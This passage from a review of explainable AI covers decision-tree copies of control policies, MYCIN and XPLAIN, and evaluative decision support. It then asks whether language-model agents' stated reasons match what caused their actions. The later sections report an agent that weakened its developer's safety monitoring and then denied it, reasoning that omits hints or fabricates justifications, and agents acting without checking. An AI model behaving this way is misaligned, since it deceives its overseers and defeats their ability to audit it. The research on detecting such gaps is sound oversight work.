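On simple tasks the tree loses little or none of the network's score, and on the moon-landing task it scored higher than the network, perhaps because the network had fitted its training too closely. On the two harder tasks the tree lost about half the score. In 2018, Bastani and colleagues' tree lost only 4% on a similar running task, but their network was much weaker and the tree had 9,757 nodes, far too many for anyone to read.

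Rudin's claim that readable models can perform as well as opaque ones therefore holds for some control tasks but has not yet been shown for others. It could still be true for the harder tasks, because these experiments tested trees trained to copy networks rather than the best possible trees. For a drone that chooses between three options using a few readings, a tree is probably the best thing to try first. For keeping a two-legged robot upright, the network with a decomposed reward is the better starting point.

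Size also limits how readable a tree is. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a person can trace one decision through a large VIPER tree but cannot work through the whole tree to predict what the agent will do. Tracing is enough to audit a single choice, but predicting behaviour takes a smaller tree, which Ringer and Tokic produced by pruning. Their method removes the branches the agent uses least, runs the policy again and restores any branch whose removal lowers the reward too much. In one version of the moon landing, a tree with 32 leaves still scored 206, compared with 237 for the tree with 1,024. They measured readability by counting leaves, and acknowledge that only studies with people can show whether smaller trees are easier to understand.

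A short policy can still be hard for a reviewer to understand. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) restates the policies of Atari agents as decision trees and linear formulas. One formula adds eight numbered variables, each multiplied by a constant such as 0.000277. A reviewer can recalculate the result but would struggle to explain how the formula relates to the game.

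### When 99% agreement is not enough

If the network continues to fly the drone and the tree serves only to explain it, everything depends on how closely the two agree. In this setting, fidelity is the share of steps on which the copy chooses the same action as the original:

fidelity = steps with the same action ÷ all steps

Suppose a flight log has 10,000 steps. On 9,900 of them the drone is cruising, and the network keeps it on course. On the other 100 the battery is low, and the network turns the drone back to recharge. A copy of the network that always stays on course has a fidelity of 99%, but it is wrong on all 100 steps where the drone did something surprising, which are the steps the reviewer will ask about. If the copy's 100 errors all fell on cruising steps instead, its fidelity would still be 99%, but it would be right on every step the reviewer asked about. An overall fidelity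 of 99% is therefore compatible with any fidelity from 0% to 100% on those 100 steps.

Bastani and colleagues proved that a policy can agree with the best policy more often than another does and still earn less reward. In their example, the best route runs left along a corridor and turns off at one point to reach a large reward. A policy that always goes left agrees with the best policy at every step except that one, but it misses the turn and earns nothing. It does worse than a policy that always goes right, which disagrees with the best policy almost everywhere but reaches a reward nearly as large at the other end.

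A better measure would weight each step by how much depends on it, as VIPER does in training. If a low-battery step has a weight of 6 and a cruising step a weight of 0.01, the copy that always carries on gets 99 out of a possible 699, or 14%. Ringer and Tokic found in pruning experiments that some branches the agent rarely used were crucial to its score, which supports weighting steps this way. But the weights come from the network's own estimates, so a reviewer should also ask for the copy's fidelity on the kind of step under review.

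A copy that agrees with the network on every recorded step can still give the wrong reason for an action, because two policies can take the same action for different reasons. If every low battery in the log occurred in the afternoon, a copy that tests the time of day will match a network that responds to the battery. The two will choose different actions on the first morning flight with a low battery. This supports Rudin's case for replacing the network with a readable policy, at least where the readable policy performs well enough, because a tree that flies the drone is itself the policy being explained.

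### Putting a policy's reasons into words

Few reviewers want to read a tree or a table of differences for every choice. Older systems used fixed templates to turn such results into sentences, and some displayed a policy as a flowchart with a question in each box. More recently, researchers have used large language models to explain separate learned policies; *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2024 example by Luo and colleagues.

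The explanation depends on what the language model is given. If it is given only the facts that the battery was at 35% and the drone went to recharge, it can write "The drone recharged to avoid a forced landing" from general knowledge of drones. It would probably write the same sentence if the policy had responded to the time of day. If it is given the differences of +7 and −3, or the tests along the tree's path, it only has to put into words a reason that another program has already computed. The numbers should appear beside the sentence so that a reviewer can compare the two.

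An engineer can test such a system by altering the policy without telling the language model. For example, the engineer could retrain the drone's network with the battery reading removed, then ask the language model again to explain a trip to the dock. If the explanation still cites the battery, that reason came from the language model's general knowledge and not from the policy.

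## Evidence for each option in decision support

Replanning, reward decomposition and decision trees all explain an action that the software has already chosen. Some researchers would rather have the software help the reviewer choose. It would show the options side by side (inspect now, recharge first or go home), with the evidence for and against each, and the reviewer would decide. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) contrasts this with the usual practice, which it calls "recommend and defend".

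Much of the groundwork comes from expert systems, programs of the 1970s and 1980s that applied specialists' knowledge to problems such as diagnosis. According to Baier and colleagues, people long believed that these systems had to be able to explain and justify their decisions to be deployed.

### What MYCIN could answer

MYCIN advised doctors on bacterial infections. Its medical knowledge consisted largely of if-then rules, each with a number for how strongly the conditions supported the conclusion. One rule was that if an organism was gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and round, there was strong evidence (0.8) that it was *Neisseria*. The program worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying the organism. It looked for rules that could achieve the goal, then tried to establish their conditions from other rules or by asking the doctor.

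Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, describe two commands that doctors could use during a consultation. When MYCIN asked whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital, the doctor could type WHY. The program replied that the answer would help determine the organism's category. It listed what it had already established, including that the organism was a gram-negative rod, and displayed the rule it was trying to apply. A second WHY moved up to the next goal, identifying the organism. HOW moved down instead, showing where a fact had come from. For the staining result, the program answered "You said so" and gave the number of the question.

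Both commands relied on a record called the history tree, which stored each goal, the rules the program had tried and the condition that made any rule fail. MYCIN could therefore explain why it had rejected an option. In one consultation, it had ruled out streptococcus because the only relevant rule required a round organism and this one was a rod. It could also list the remaining candidates with their strengths, such as 0.74 for *E. coli* and 0.70 for *Bacteroides*, so a doctor could see how close the second was to the first.

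These explanations were faithful, since the rules did produce the conclusions, but they didn't show why anyone should believe the rules. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* argues that MYCIN's links between data and hypotheses condensed deeper models of disease, and that only those models could justify the links.

### Why XPLAIN recorded the design

Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, compares expert systems that could not justify their actions to a cook who follows a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. The programmer needed certain knowledge to write the program, but the program ran correctly without it, so nobody stored it.

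Swartout's test case was a program that recommended doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose effective dose is close to its toxic one. In an older version, the explanations were the program's code translated into English. The one for calcium was that if the level in the blood was above 10, the program set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75 and added high calcium to a list of reasons. This was accurate, but it mixed medical information with the program's bookkeeping and left out why calcium mattered.

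XPLAIN used an automatic programmer to write the advice program and kept a record of how it had done so. The automatic programmer worked from two bodies of knowledge:

- **The domain model** held facts about causes. For example, low potassium and digitalis both make other parts of the heart more likely to take over its pace-setting, which can lead to a dangerous rhythm.
- **The domain principles** held general methods. One was to look for any finding that adds to a drug's dangers and to reduce the dose if the patient has it.

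The automatic programmer matched this principle against the facts, identified two such findings, low potassium and high calcium, and wrote a check for each. A record called the refinement structure connected every step of the finished program to the goal it served, so XPLAIN could describe the danger when a doctor asked why the program requested the potassium level. If the doctor asked about calcium next, XPLAIN gave a shorter answer that pointed out the similarity.

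A similar record for the drone's firmware rule would connect the trip to the dock with the danger of a forced landing. It might not justify the 40% threshold, though, because the developer had to supply any numerical weights XPLAIN needed. XPLAIN's explanations also justified only the step the program was taking, so a reviewer who preferred another step would learn little about that step's merits.

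### Weights and scores

Multi-criteria decision analysis is a family of methods for comparing options on several criteria. In the simplest form, someone scores each option on each criterion from 0 (the worst of the options) to 1 (the best), and gives each criterion a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. If *w*ⱼ is the weight of criterion *j* and *s*ⱼ(*a*) is the score of option *a* on it, the option's total is V(*a*) = Σ *w*ⱼ*s*ⱼ(*a*).

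| Criterion | Weight | Inspect now | Recharge first | Go home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection completed | 0.48 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| No delay | 0.14 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No forced landing | 0.38 | 0 | 0.875 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.52 |

Each criterion's weight is the gap between the best and worst options on that criterion, divided by the sum of the gaps. The gaps are 10 points for the inspection, 3 for delay and 8 for a forced landing, which sum to 21. A weight reflects how much these options differ on a criterion. If all three options were equally safe, safety would have no weight, however much the operator cared about it.

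The reviewer explains the ranking by comparing two columns. Recharging gains 0.33 over inspecting now on safety (0.875 × 0.38) and loses 0.14 on delay, so it comes out ahead by 0.19. Both options score the same on inspection, so that criterion doesn't affect the difference. Reward decomposition uses the same subtraction, but here the reviewer can challenge the scores and weights separately. Battery data can settle doubts about a safety score. But if the reviewer thinks delay deserves as much weight as safety, inspecting now ranks higher, and battery data can't show that this weighting is wrong.

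Listing the scores also helps a reviewer spot odd ones. Going home gets the maximum score for avoiding delay because the inspection never happens and so cannot be late. Changing that score to 0 would lower the total for going home to 0.38, but recharging would still have the highest total.

Adding up scores assumes that a strength on one criterion can make up for a weakness on another. If the operator would never accept a risk above 5%, inspecting now should be ruled out before the scores are added.

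### The drone's options side by side

The next table lists evidence for and against each of the three options in the same choice, along with a condition under which that option would be best.

| Option | Evidence for | Evidence against | Best if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect now | Completes the inspection (+10) without delay | 8% risk of a forced landing (−8) | The present risk is below 4% |
| Recharge first | Completes the inspection (+10) and cuts the risk to 1% | Delay (−3) and the remaining risk (−1) | The present estimates are right |
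| Go home | No risk of a forced landing | No inspection | The inspection is worth less than 4 points |

The last column comes from a sensitivity test, which finds how far an input can change before a different option becomes best. Let *p* be the risk of a forced landing if the drone inspects now, *q* the risk after recharging, *L* the penalty for a forced landing and *d* the penalty for delay. Recharging first is better than inspecting now when the risk it avoids is worth more than the delay:

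*L*(*p* − *q*) > *d*, or equivalently *p* > *q* + *d*/*L*

With the drone's figures, the formula gives the 4% threshold (1% + 3/100). The threshold would fall to 2.5% if a forced landing lost 200 points instead of 100, and rise to 6% if the delay lost 5 points instead of 3.

The reviewer can then compare the threshold with the uncertainty in the estimate. If the 8% figure could be off by three percentage points, the true risk lies between 5% and 11%, and recharging is the better choice throughout that range. If the figure could be off by five points, the range includes values below 4%, and the reviewer may want to test the battery before deciding.

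### Miller's proposal

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) describes two imaginary friends with excellent judgement. Bluster always says which decision is right and defends it, even when unsure. Prudence asks what the person deciding is thinking of doing and gives the evidence for and against it, but never gives an answer. Of more than 100 people at a talk, three preferred Bluster. Miller argues that current explainable AI resembles Bluster, and proposes "evaluative AI", which would resemble Prudence.

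Contrastive explanation belongs with Bluster in this scheme. It gives evidence for the recommended option and against the others, which Miller considers a form of persuasion. An evaluative system would also show evidence against the leading option and for the alternatives, and would compare any two options the person chose. It might narrow the list but would not necessarily recommend anything.

The argument rests on research showing that experts often start with a hunch and then look for evidence about it. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixated on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The best decisions came from trainees who reached an early conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. A system supports this process when it supplies evidence on request and interrupts it when it gives its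 own answer.

Miller sketches a screen for diagnosing skin lesions. The software narrows seven possible diagnoses to three, and the doctor selects one to examine. For basal cell carcinoma, the screen lists the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for, and its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent colour change as evidence against. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a working tool that does something similar with images of skin cancer.

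Software needs a way to calculate such evidence. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, use a measure called weight of evidence. For a hypothesis *h* and an observation *x*, it is

woe(*h* | *x*) = log [P(*x* | *h*) / P(*x* | not *h*)]

A positive log ratio supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. Suppose the voltage dips before 40% of the drone's forced landings and 10% of its safe flights. The ratio is 4 and its natural logarithm is about 1.4, so a dip supports the hypothesis that this flight will end in a forced landing. The person can give less weight to evidence they consider unimportant, as a dermatologist might ignore hair in a photograph.

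Weight of evidence concerns what is true, but a choice of action also depends on what people value. For example, the voltage dip does not determine how long a delay is acceptable. Miller acknowledges that evaluative AI does not help determine people's values, so using it to choose actions also requires something like the weights in multi-criteria analysis.

### Tests of evaluative AI

Le and colleagues ran the first controlled comparison they knew of. They asked 302 people to judge whether each of 12 houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw a model's prediction and the evidence for it. A second group saw the same evidence without the prediction. A third saw the evidence for and against all three prices, again without a prediction. They chose the houses so that the model was wrong for half of them.

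| Measure | Prediction and its evidence | Its evidence only | Evidence for every price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Average time in minutes | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

The group with evidence for every price had the best Brier score, which rewards people for being confident when right and unsure when wrong. However, when a model is wrong half the time, any design that makes people rely on it less has an advantage. If the rates in the first two rows stayed the same with a more accurate model, the group that saw predictions would make fewer of these two kinds of error once the model was right more than about 76% of the time.

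A test with a more accurate model found no difference in participants' accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. The simulated AI was right 70% of the time. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds on average, compared with 28.9 for those who received only a recommendation.

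Benk and Miller argue that people decided differently even though their accuracy was equal. Those who received recommendations needed less evidence to accept that a theme was present, especially if the recommendation came with an explanation. Those who only explored the evidence needed roughly as much as people with no AI. People who need less evidence miss fewer themes but accept more false ones, so whether this does harm depends on which error is worse. For a reviewer who approves irreversible actions, false acceptance is probably worse.

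*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested parts of the idea under more realistic conditions. In the study, 35 medical providers had limited time to decide on blood transfusions and brain surgery for injured children in simulated cases. A display that summarised the patient's information did not significantly improve their decisions compared with no AI support. A display that added a recommendation did significantly improve them, with 1.8 times the odds of a correct decision, even though a quarter of the recommendations were wrong. The difference between the two displays was not significant, and neither slowed the providers down.

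In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical-care physicians difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Some saw one recommended treatment, some saw two or three options to consider, and others saw options to avoid. A panel of five experts had rated every possible treatment. Physicians chose a top-rated treatment in 56.3% of decisions with one recommendation, 47.9% with options to consider, 42.9% with options to avoid and 47.1% without advice. Only the difference between one recommendation and options to avoid was statistically significant.

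The recommendations were poor, and physicians who always followed them would have chosen well only 31.8% of the time. Many instead changed a weak recommendation to a similar but better treatment, which suggests that a single recommendation does not necessarily stop people from thinking. Some of those who saw several options found them confusing, and one complained of "opposing recommendations with similar confidence".

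Neither medical study tested Miller's full proposal, because a summary of the patient's condition or a list of treatments does not give the evidence for and against each option. But the studies show that withholding the recommendation or offering more options is not enough to improve experts' decisions.

Miller worried that people who ignore explanations might ignore evidence too. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports more encouraging results from a fact-checking study. Of 208 participants, 64% opened both evidence documents for every claim they assessed, and only three never opened either. Participants may not have weighed the documents they opened, but they rated the evidence useful more often than anything else on the screen.

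### Proposing an alternative and getting a plan back

Evaluative AI lets people examine their own ideas, but an idea for a plan may be incomplete or impossible. *RADAR-X*, by Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, describes a planning system that helps the user repair such an idea. The user enters a foil, such as a short sequence of actions. Contrastive replanning treats the foil only as a constraint, but RADAR-X also treats it as a clue to what the user wants and can keep part of it.

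In the main example, a fire chief in Tempe, Arizona, is planning the response to a small fire. The chief wants to send both small and big engines, post on social media and address the press in person. In the system's model, sending the small engines rules out the big ones, and a social media post rules out the press address. RADAR-X first shows the chief the smallest correction that proves the foil impossible. Here, one of the two conflicts is enough. It then offers three ways to reach a revised plan:

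- **Closest plan:** the planner keeps as much of the foil as it can. In the example, it keeps the small engines and the press address.
- **Conflict sets:** the chief sees each group of actions that cannot go together and chooses what to drop.
- **Plausible sets:** the chief sees the largest workable combinations and picks one.

The first requires the least work from the chief, but the planner may drop the actions the chief cares about most. The other two let the chief decide, but they require searching through subsets of the foil, and the number of subsets grows exponentially with the foil's length. For a foil of four actions, each of these two took about 30 seconds, and the explanation took 51 seconds. If a foil is possible but has a higher plan cost than the original plan, RADAR-X reports the difference and lets the user insist on the foil. The drone's reviewer could then learn that inspecting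 now gives up 4 points and choose it anyway.

Valmeekam and colleagues tested the explanations, but not the revised plans, by giving 35 students a delivery problem. Of the 32 who asked for an explanation, 20 asked why the system had suggested its plan and 12 asked why it had not suggested theirs. Among those 12, 83% accepted the system's plan after receiving two corrections one at a time, compared with 42% of those who received both at once. The students chose which question to ask, so the groups may have differed from the start. Acceptance is also a weak measure for a method meant to help people pursue their own preferences.

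### The reviewer's time and the system's choice of evidence

Miller expects evaluative AI to require more mental effort and recommends it for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes. The extra time was negligible in the house-price experiment, where every group had evidence to read. In the word task it was about 20 seconds per decision, which is trivial for a decision made once a day.

If an agent acts ten times a minute, spending 48.5 seconds on each choice would require about eight reviewers working constantly. Reviewing bare recommendations at 28.9 seconds each would still require about five, so reviewing every action takes too many people with either display. Reviewers would use their time better by comparing the options once for a whole class of situations. The engineer could study the drone's three options, approve a rule to inspect now whenever the risk is below 4%, and ask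 to see only the cases close to that threshold. The agent can then act at full speed on a rule whose reasons someone has examined.

The hardest objection to answer is that software still decides what the reviewer sees. In Le and colleagues' second experiment, all the evidence about one house favoured a medium price, with strong evidence against a high one. Everyone who saw evidence for every price chose medium, but the correct answer was high. Narrowing the list carries a similar risk, because the right diagnosis may be among the four that the software removed. The drone's table lists nothing about people under the flight path, and a reviewer who trusts its balanced layout may not notice the gap.

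Designers can reduce this risk by letting the reviewer restore discarded options and add options or criteria the software lacks. They should also store the discarded options in the decision record. Miller recommends recording which alternatives the person rejected and why, along with any evidence the person used that the software did not have.

A balanced table can also justify a choice that the agent has already made without giving its cause, as with the firmware rule.

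The approach is therefore most practical when a person will make the decision, has at least a few minutes, faces a handful of options and knows things the software does not. Examples include deciding whether to launch in marginal weather, or whether a language-model agent should delete a customer's old records, archive them or ask the owner first. When time is short or the evidence is complicated, Sivaraman and colleagues suggest showing the most direct advice first and letting the person open further options. The drone's display would then show "recharge first" with the 4% threshold, and the person could tap once to see the full table.

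## Whether a language-model agent's stated reason matches its cause

A language-model agent that books flights or tidies a company's folders usually has no planning model, decision tree or separate estimate for each type of reward, so a program has little from which to compute a reason for the agent's actions. However, many of these agents write out some reasoning before they act, and they will also answer questions about an action afterwards. Both kinds of text are stated reasons, and either can be wrong about what produced the action.

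### How the agent picks an action

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. To make an agent, developers add descriptions of tools to the text. When the model writes a tool call in the right format, the software carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there.

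*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva. The agent's search returns one reservation but a count of two matches. The agent could cancel the reservation it can see, open the other one, or ask the user which one they mean, and its choice is whichever of these the model writes next.

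Let *h* be the history up to that point, *r* the reasoning the model writes, *a* the action, and *e* an explanation that the reviewer asks for later. The model produces them in order, each with a probability that depends on what came before:

P(*r* | *h*), then P(*a* | *h*, *r*), then P(*e* | *h*, *r*, *a*)

The model's reasoning is in its input when it writes the action, so the reasoning can influence the choice. It may also make no difference, because the history is in the input too and could determine the action on its own. The explanation written after the action can't have caused it.

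When a model is asked to explain an earlier action, it may no longer have the reasoning it produced at the time. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) note in *Computation, Not Memory* that the standard chat formats of the two models they tested remove old reasoning from the prompt at each new turn. An agent that explains itself a turn later is then in much the same position as an outsider reading the log. An agent can also make plainly false statements about what it did. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one OpenAI agent weakened the company's safety monitoring and then denied doing so.

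### The case for using stated reasons

Stated reasons take little extra effort to collect, because the agent often writes them anyway, and anyone who knows the language can read them. They are also available for tasks that no planning model could cover. The drone's designers could list three options and put a value on each, but nobody can list every action open to an agent that answers a company's email. In its written reasoning, that agent can mention an odd request or a doubt about a customer's identity that no designer anticipated.

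All of this helps an auditor only if the text is connected to the action. Mouseli and Moayedi provide some of the best evidence that it can be. They built a small file system in which an agent must archive every unlocked log file and never touch a locked one. From time to time, a background job switches a file between locked and unlocked and reports which file changed, but not whether it is now locked. The agent has to work that out from the history, all of which stays in its prompt.

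The two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, can run with or without written reasoning. Without it, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule, compared with between 1.4% and 2.3% with it, depending on how much earlier text stayed in the prompt. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rate fell from 15.2% without reasoning to between 3.4% and 4.8% with it.

The content of Qwen3-8B's reasoning mattered, not just the extra computation it allowed before the answer. To separate the two, Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 saved histories and replaced the reasoning with an equally long row of dots. The model then broke the rule in 47% of its attempts, about the same as with no reasoning (49%), compared with 6% when it had its own reasoning.

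They also made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked. Given the reasoning it had written for the locked version, neither model moved the locked file in any pair. Given the reasoning it had written for the unlocked version, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs, and Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104. With that same reasoning, the models moved the file almost equally often when it was unlocked (45 and 41 pairs). Once the reasoning was fixed, changing the history altered the choice in at most two pairs.

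The action depends on the reasoning less consistently than these results suggest. In a harder version, where the lock had switched once, Qwen3-8B still followed the swapped reasoning, but the swap changed little for Qwen3.5-9B. And when Mouseli and Moayedi edited only the statements about the lock in a finished piece of reasoning, the move changed in just one pair. The action seems to follow the plan the reasoning reaches. "The file is unlocked" may have helped produce that plan, but the sentence itself has little effect by the time the model acts. An auditor would want to know about the lock because the action should depend on it, but this experiment can't show that the sentence about the lock determined the action.

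### Reasons that leave out the first cause

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that irrelevant features of a question could sway a model's answer without appearing in its explanation. According to *Mind the GAP* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that when models used a hint they had been given, their written reasoning mentioned it in fewer than 20% of cases.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, looked for a similar problem in tool calls. They trained a probe to predict whether a model would call a tool. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, as input. With activations from just before the first word of reasoning, the probe scored above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

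This alone doesn't show that the reasoning had no effect on the decision. Some of the requests came with no suitable tool, so a person could have predicted the outcome too. Esakkiraja and colleagues therefore tried to change the decision by altering the model's activations. They calculated the average difference in activations between cases that ended in a tool call and cases that did not, and added or subtracted a multiple of it while the model ran. With reasoning on, the largest multiple reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and whether it was added or subtracted. A difference taken from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none.

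In one case, the user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", and the only available tool set the volume. Normally the model replied that it couldn't play songs. Under the push, its reasoning stated that the tool only adjusted the volume, raised the question of what the user might want, and concluded that it should set the volume to 100. Such reasoning was typical when the push turned a decision into a tool call. On one benchmark, two language models acting as judges agreed on how to classify the reasoning in 58 such decisions by Qwen3-4B. In 53, the reasoning contained invented facts, default settings or user wishes. In the other five, it acknowledged an obstacle and dismissed it.

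A reviewer who read that text would not guess that the researchers had interfered. But the text may still have helped the interference work, because Esakkiraja and colleagues kept up the push while the model was writing. On the same benchmark, the push towards a tool call reversed 62% of Qwen3-4B's decisions with reasoning on and 29% with it off. The push may have distorted the reasoning, and the reasoning may then have led to the call, which would fit Mouseli and Moayedi's results. In that case, the stated reason would be one cause of the call but would omit the interference, which is the cause an auditor most needs to find.

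### Does the agent follow its own reasoning?

*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) splits the question in two: whether the stated decision follows from the reasoning, and whether the action matches the stated decision. Wang's agents played poker, where a program can compute a reference action for every choice.

The rule compares a player's equity with the pot odds. Equity is the player's estimated share of the pot, roughly the chance of winning it. Pot odds are the cost of staying in divided by the sum of the pot and that cost, so a player who must pay 10 chips to stay in for a pot of 50 has pot odds of 10/60, or 0.167. Under the prompt's instructions, the agent was to fold if its equity was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call, which means paying to stay in. The agent had to write its estimates of both numbers, the rule and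 its decision, followed by a command for the game to carry out.

| Model | Command contradicts the stated decision | Decision contradicts the stated numbers and rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 11.3% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 1.4% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1.8% | Not tested |

For the first column, Wang compared the command with the decision that the agent had written on a labelled line. Gemini reasoned freely before that line and did not have to write out the numbers and the rule. When Wang used a program that searched the free text for phrases like "should raise", the mismatch appeared to be 26.4% for Haiku and 22.0% for Gemini, but the program often counted an option that the agent had rejected as its decision. Checking an agent's actions against its words is therefore more reliable when the agent has to state its decision in a fixed format.

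Agreement on this step is easy to achieve, though, because the command comes just after the stated decision and the model only has to repeat itself. The check is still worth running on every action because it takes almost no effort and a failure is easy to interpret.

The other step went wrong more often. Of 1,928 Haiku decisions with complete answers, 731 differed from the reference action, and Wang could sort 653 of these by cause. In 37.8% of the 653, the agent had misjudged its equity by a wide margin, and 28.8% were close calls. In the other 33.4%, the estimates were reasonable and the rule was right, but the decision didn't follow from them. This last kind of error accounted for 8.4% of the 466 DeepSeek mistakes that Wang could sort.

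In one hand, Haiku estimated its equity at 0.42 and its pot odds at 0.167. Under the rule, it should have raised because its equity was above the threshold of 0.217, but it called and mentioned the hand's "marginal strength". In 99.5% of its 218 errors of this kind, Haiku acted more cautiously than the rule required. If it had simply been bad at comparing numbers, it should have erred in both directions.

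Wang then told the agent to apply the rule mechanically and not to comment on how good the hand looked. In a new run, the share of decisions that misapplied the rule fell from 13.9% to 6.8%, and agreement with the reference action rose from 60.6% to 68.8%. This one instruction made the stated reasoning a better guide to the decision, although nearly all the remaining errors still erred toward caution.

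These numbers should be interpreted with care. The prompt supplied the rule word for word, so the agent was repeating an instruction when it stated the rule. Its remark about marginal strength was a second stated reason and fitted the action better. A reviewer who read the whole answer would have noticed the conflict. The rule is also crude, and calling may sometimes have been a good play.

More importantly, both steps compare one piece of the agent's text with another, so neither establishes what caused the agent's choice. An agent already inclined to call could have written a lower estimate of its equity to justify calling, and its reasoning would still have passed both checks.

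### Beliefs, values and choices

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried to find the causes of an agent's actions by looking beyond the text it wrote. The agent, the open model gpt-oss-20b, had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal on a nine-by-nine grid, choosing left, right, up or down each turn. When it made a bad move, they wanted to know whether it had misjudged its situation, preferred the wrong outcome or failed to act on correct beliefs and preferences.

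To estimate the agent's beliefs, they trained probes to read its position, whether it held the key and whether the door was open from its activations. To estimate how much it valued each situation, they searched for the values that would make its actual moves most likely. They then calculated:

belief-action gap = expected value of the best action, given the agent's beliefs − expected value of the action it took

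If the drone believed that the risk of a forced landing was 8% but chose to inspect now, the gap would be 4, because recharging first was worth +6 and inspecting now was worth +2. The gap would still be 4 if the true risk were 3%, because it measures only whether the action fits the belief.

A second measure, the value of perfect information, is how much the agent could expect to gain by knowing its exact situation before choosing. The table shows averages over 3,194 decisions. For the "before" column, Okcu and colleagues made the model choose a move without reasoning.

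| Measure | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Uncertainty of the beliefs that the probes read | 1.494 | 2.085 |

After reasoning, the agent's moves fitted its estimated beliefs better, even though those beliefs had become less certain. The reasoning apparently helped the agent use information rather than form a clearer picture of the grid. This is tentative because the estimates of what the agent valued predicted its moves poorly. In situations kept aside for testing, they predicted 29.2% of moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. Part of the gap may therefore come from bad estimates of the agent's values.

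Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the reasoning at many points and made the agent choose immediately. In the median case, its preferred move stopped changing 49% of the way through the reasoning. In 753 decisions, they found a sentence that announced the final choice. The preference had nearly always settled before that sentence, typically by more than 500 tokens. Much of what looks like deliberation therefore comes after the choice has settled.

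That later text could still have changed the outcome. When the researchers inserted a sentence stating that the agent's second-choice move was correct, the agent usually switched to it. It did so in 62.5% of cases even when it had given its eventual move a probability of at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases. So a reviewer can't assume that the second half of the reasoning had no effect on the choice, or that the agent was still undecided when it wrote it.

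In three decisions the agent walked into a wall, yet when the researchers asked it about its situation, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. Okcu and colleagues point out that such answers come from a separate run of the model and may draw on information that the original decision did not use. The same is true of explanations that a reviewer asks for afterwards.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a larger test of 36 older agents. They used tasks like the Sophia Silva request, where it was always wrong to act on the visible record without checking or asking a question. The agents did so in 54% of runs when the search returned one record and a count of two, and in 20% when it listed both records. Most could report the count correctly when asked separately, and many mentioned it in their reasoning but acted anyway. A reviewer who skimmed that reasoning might conclude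 that the agent had taken the second record into account.

The three newest models in the study, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra, opened the second record every time they saw the count, and never went on to act. This is a large improvement, so the failure rates of older and smaller models may be a poor guide to those of current ones. Zhao and colleagues measured what the agents did, not whether their stated reasons were true, so the result doesn't show that the newest models' reasons are faithful.

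### Tracing an action to earlier text

Instead of asking the agent, a reviewer can measure which parts of the history made the action more likely. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, do this in two stages. They first divide the history into components, such as the user's request, a search result or a memory that the agent retrieved. A program then reveals the components to the model one at a time and records the probability of the action that the agent eventually took. The gain from component *i* is

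g_i = log P(*a* | components 1 to *i*) − log P(*a* | components 1 to *i* − 1)

Suppose a language model were flying the drone. The probability that it recharges might be 20% after it receives its instructions, 25% after the weather report and 90% after the battery reading. The gain is about 0.2 for the weather and 1.3 for the battery, so the reviewer would look at the battery reading first. (These numbers are invented.)

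The second stage scores each sentence within the most influential components. One part of the score is how far the log-probability of the action falls when the program deletes the sentence. The other compares the log-probability given only that sentence with the log-probability given the full text up to that point. When the two are added, the full-text terms cancel, which leaves

score = log P(*a* | only this sentence) − log P(*a* | everything except this sentence)

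A high score means that the sentence alone does more to bring about the action than the rest of the text does.

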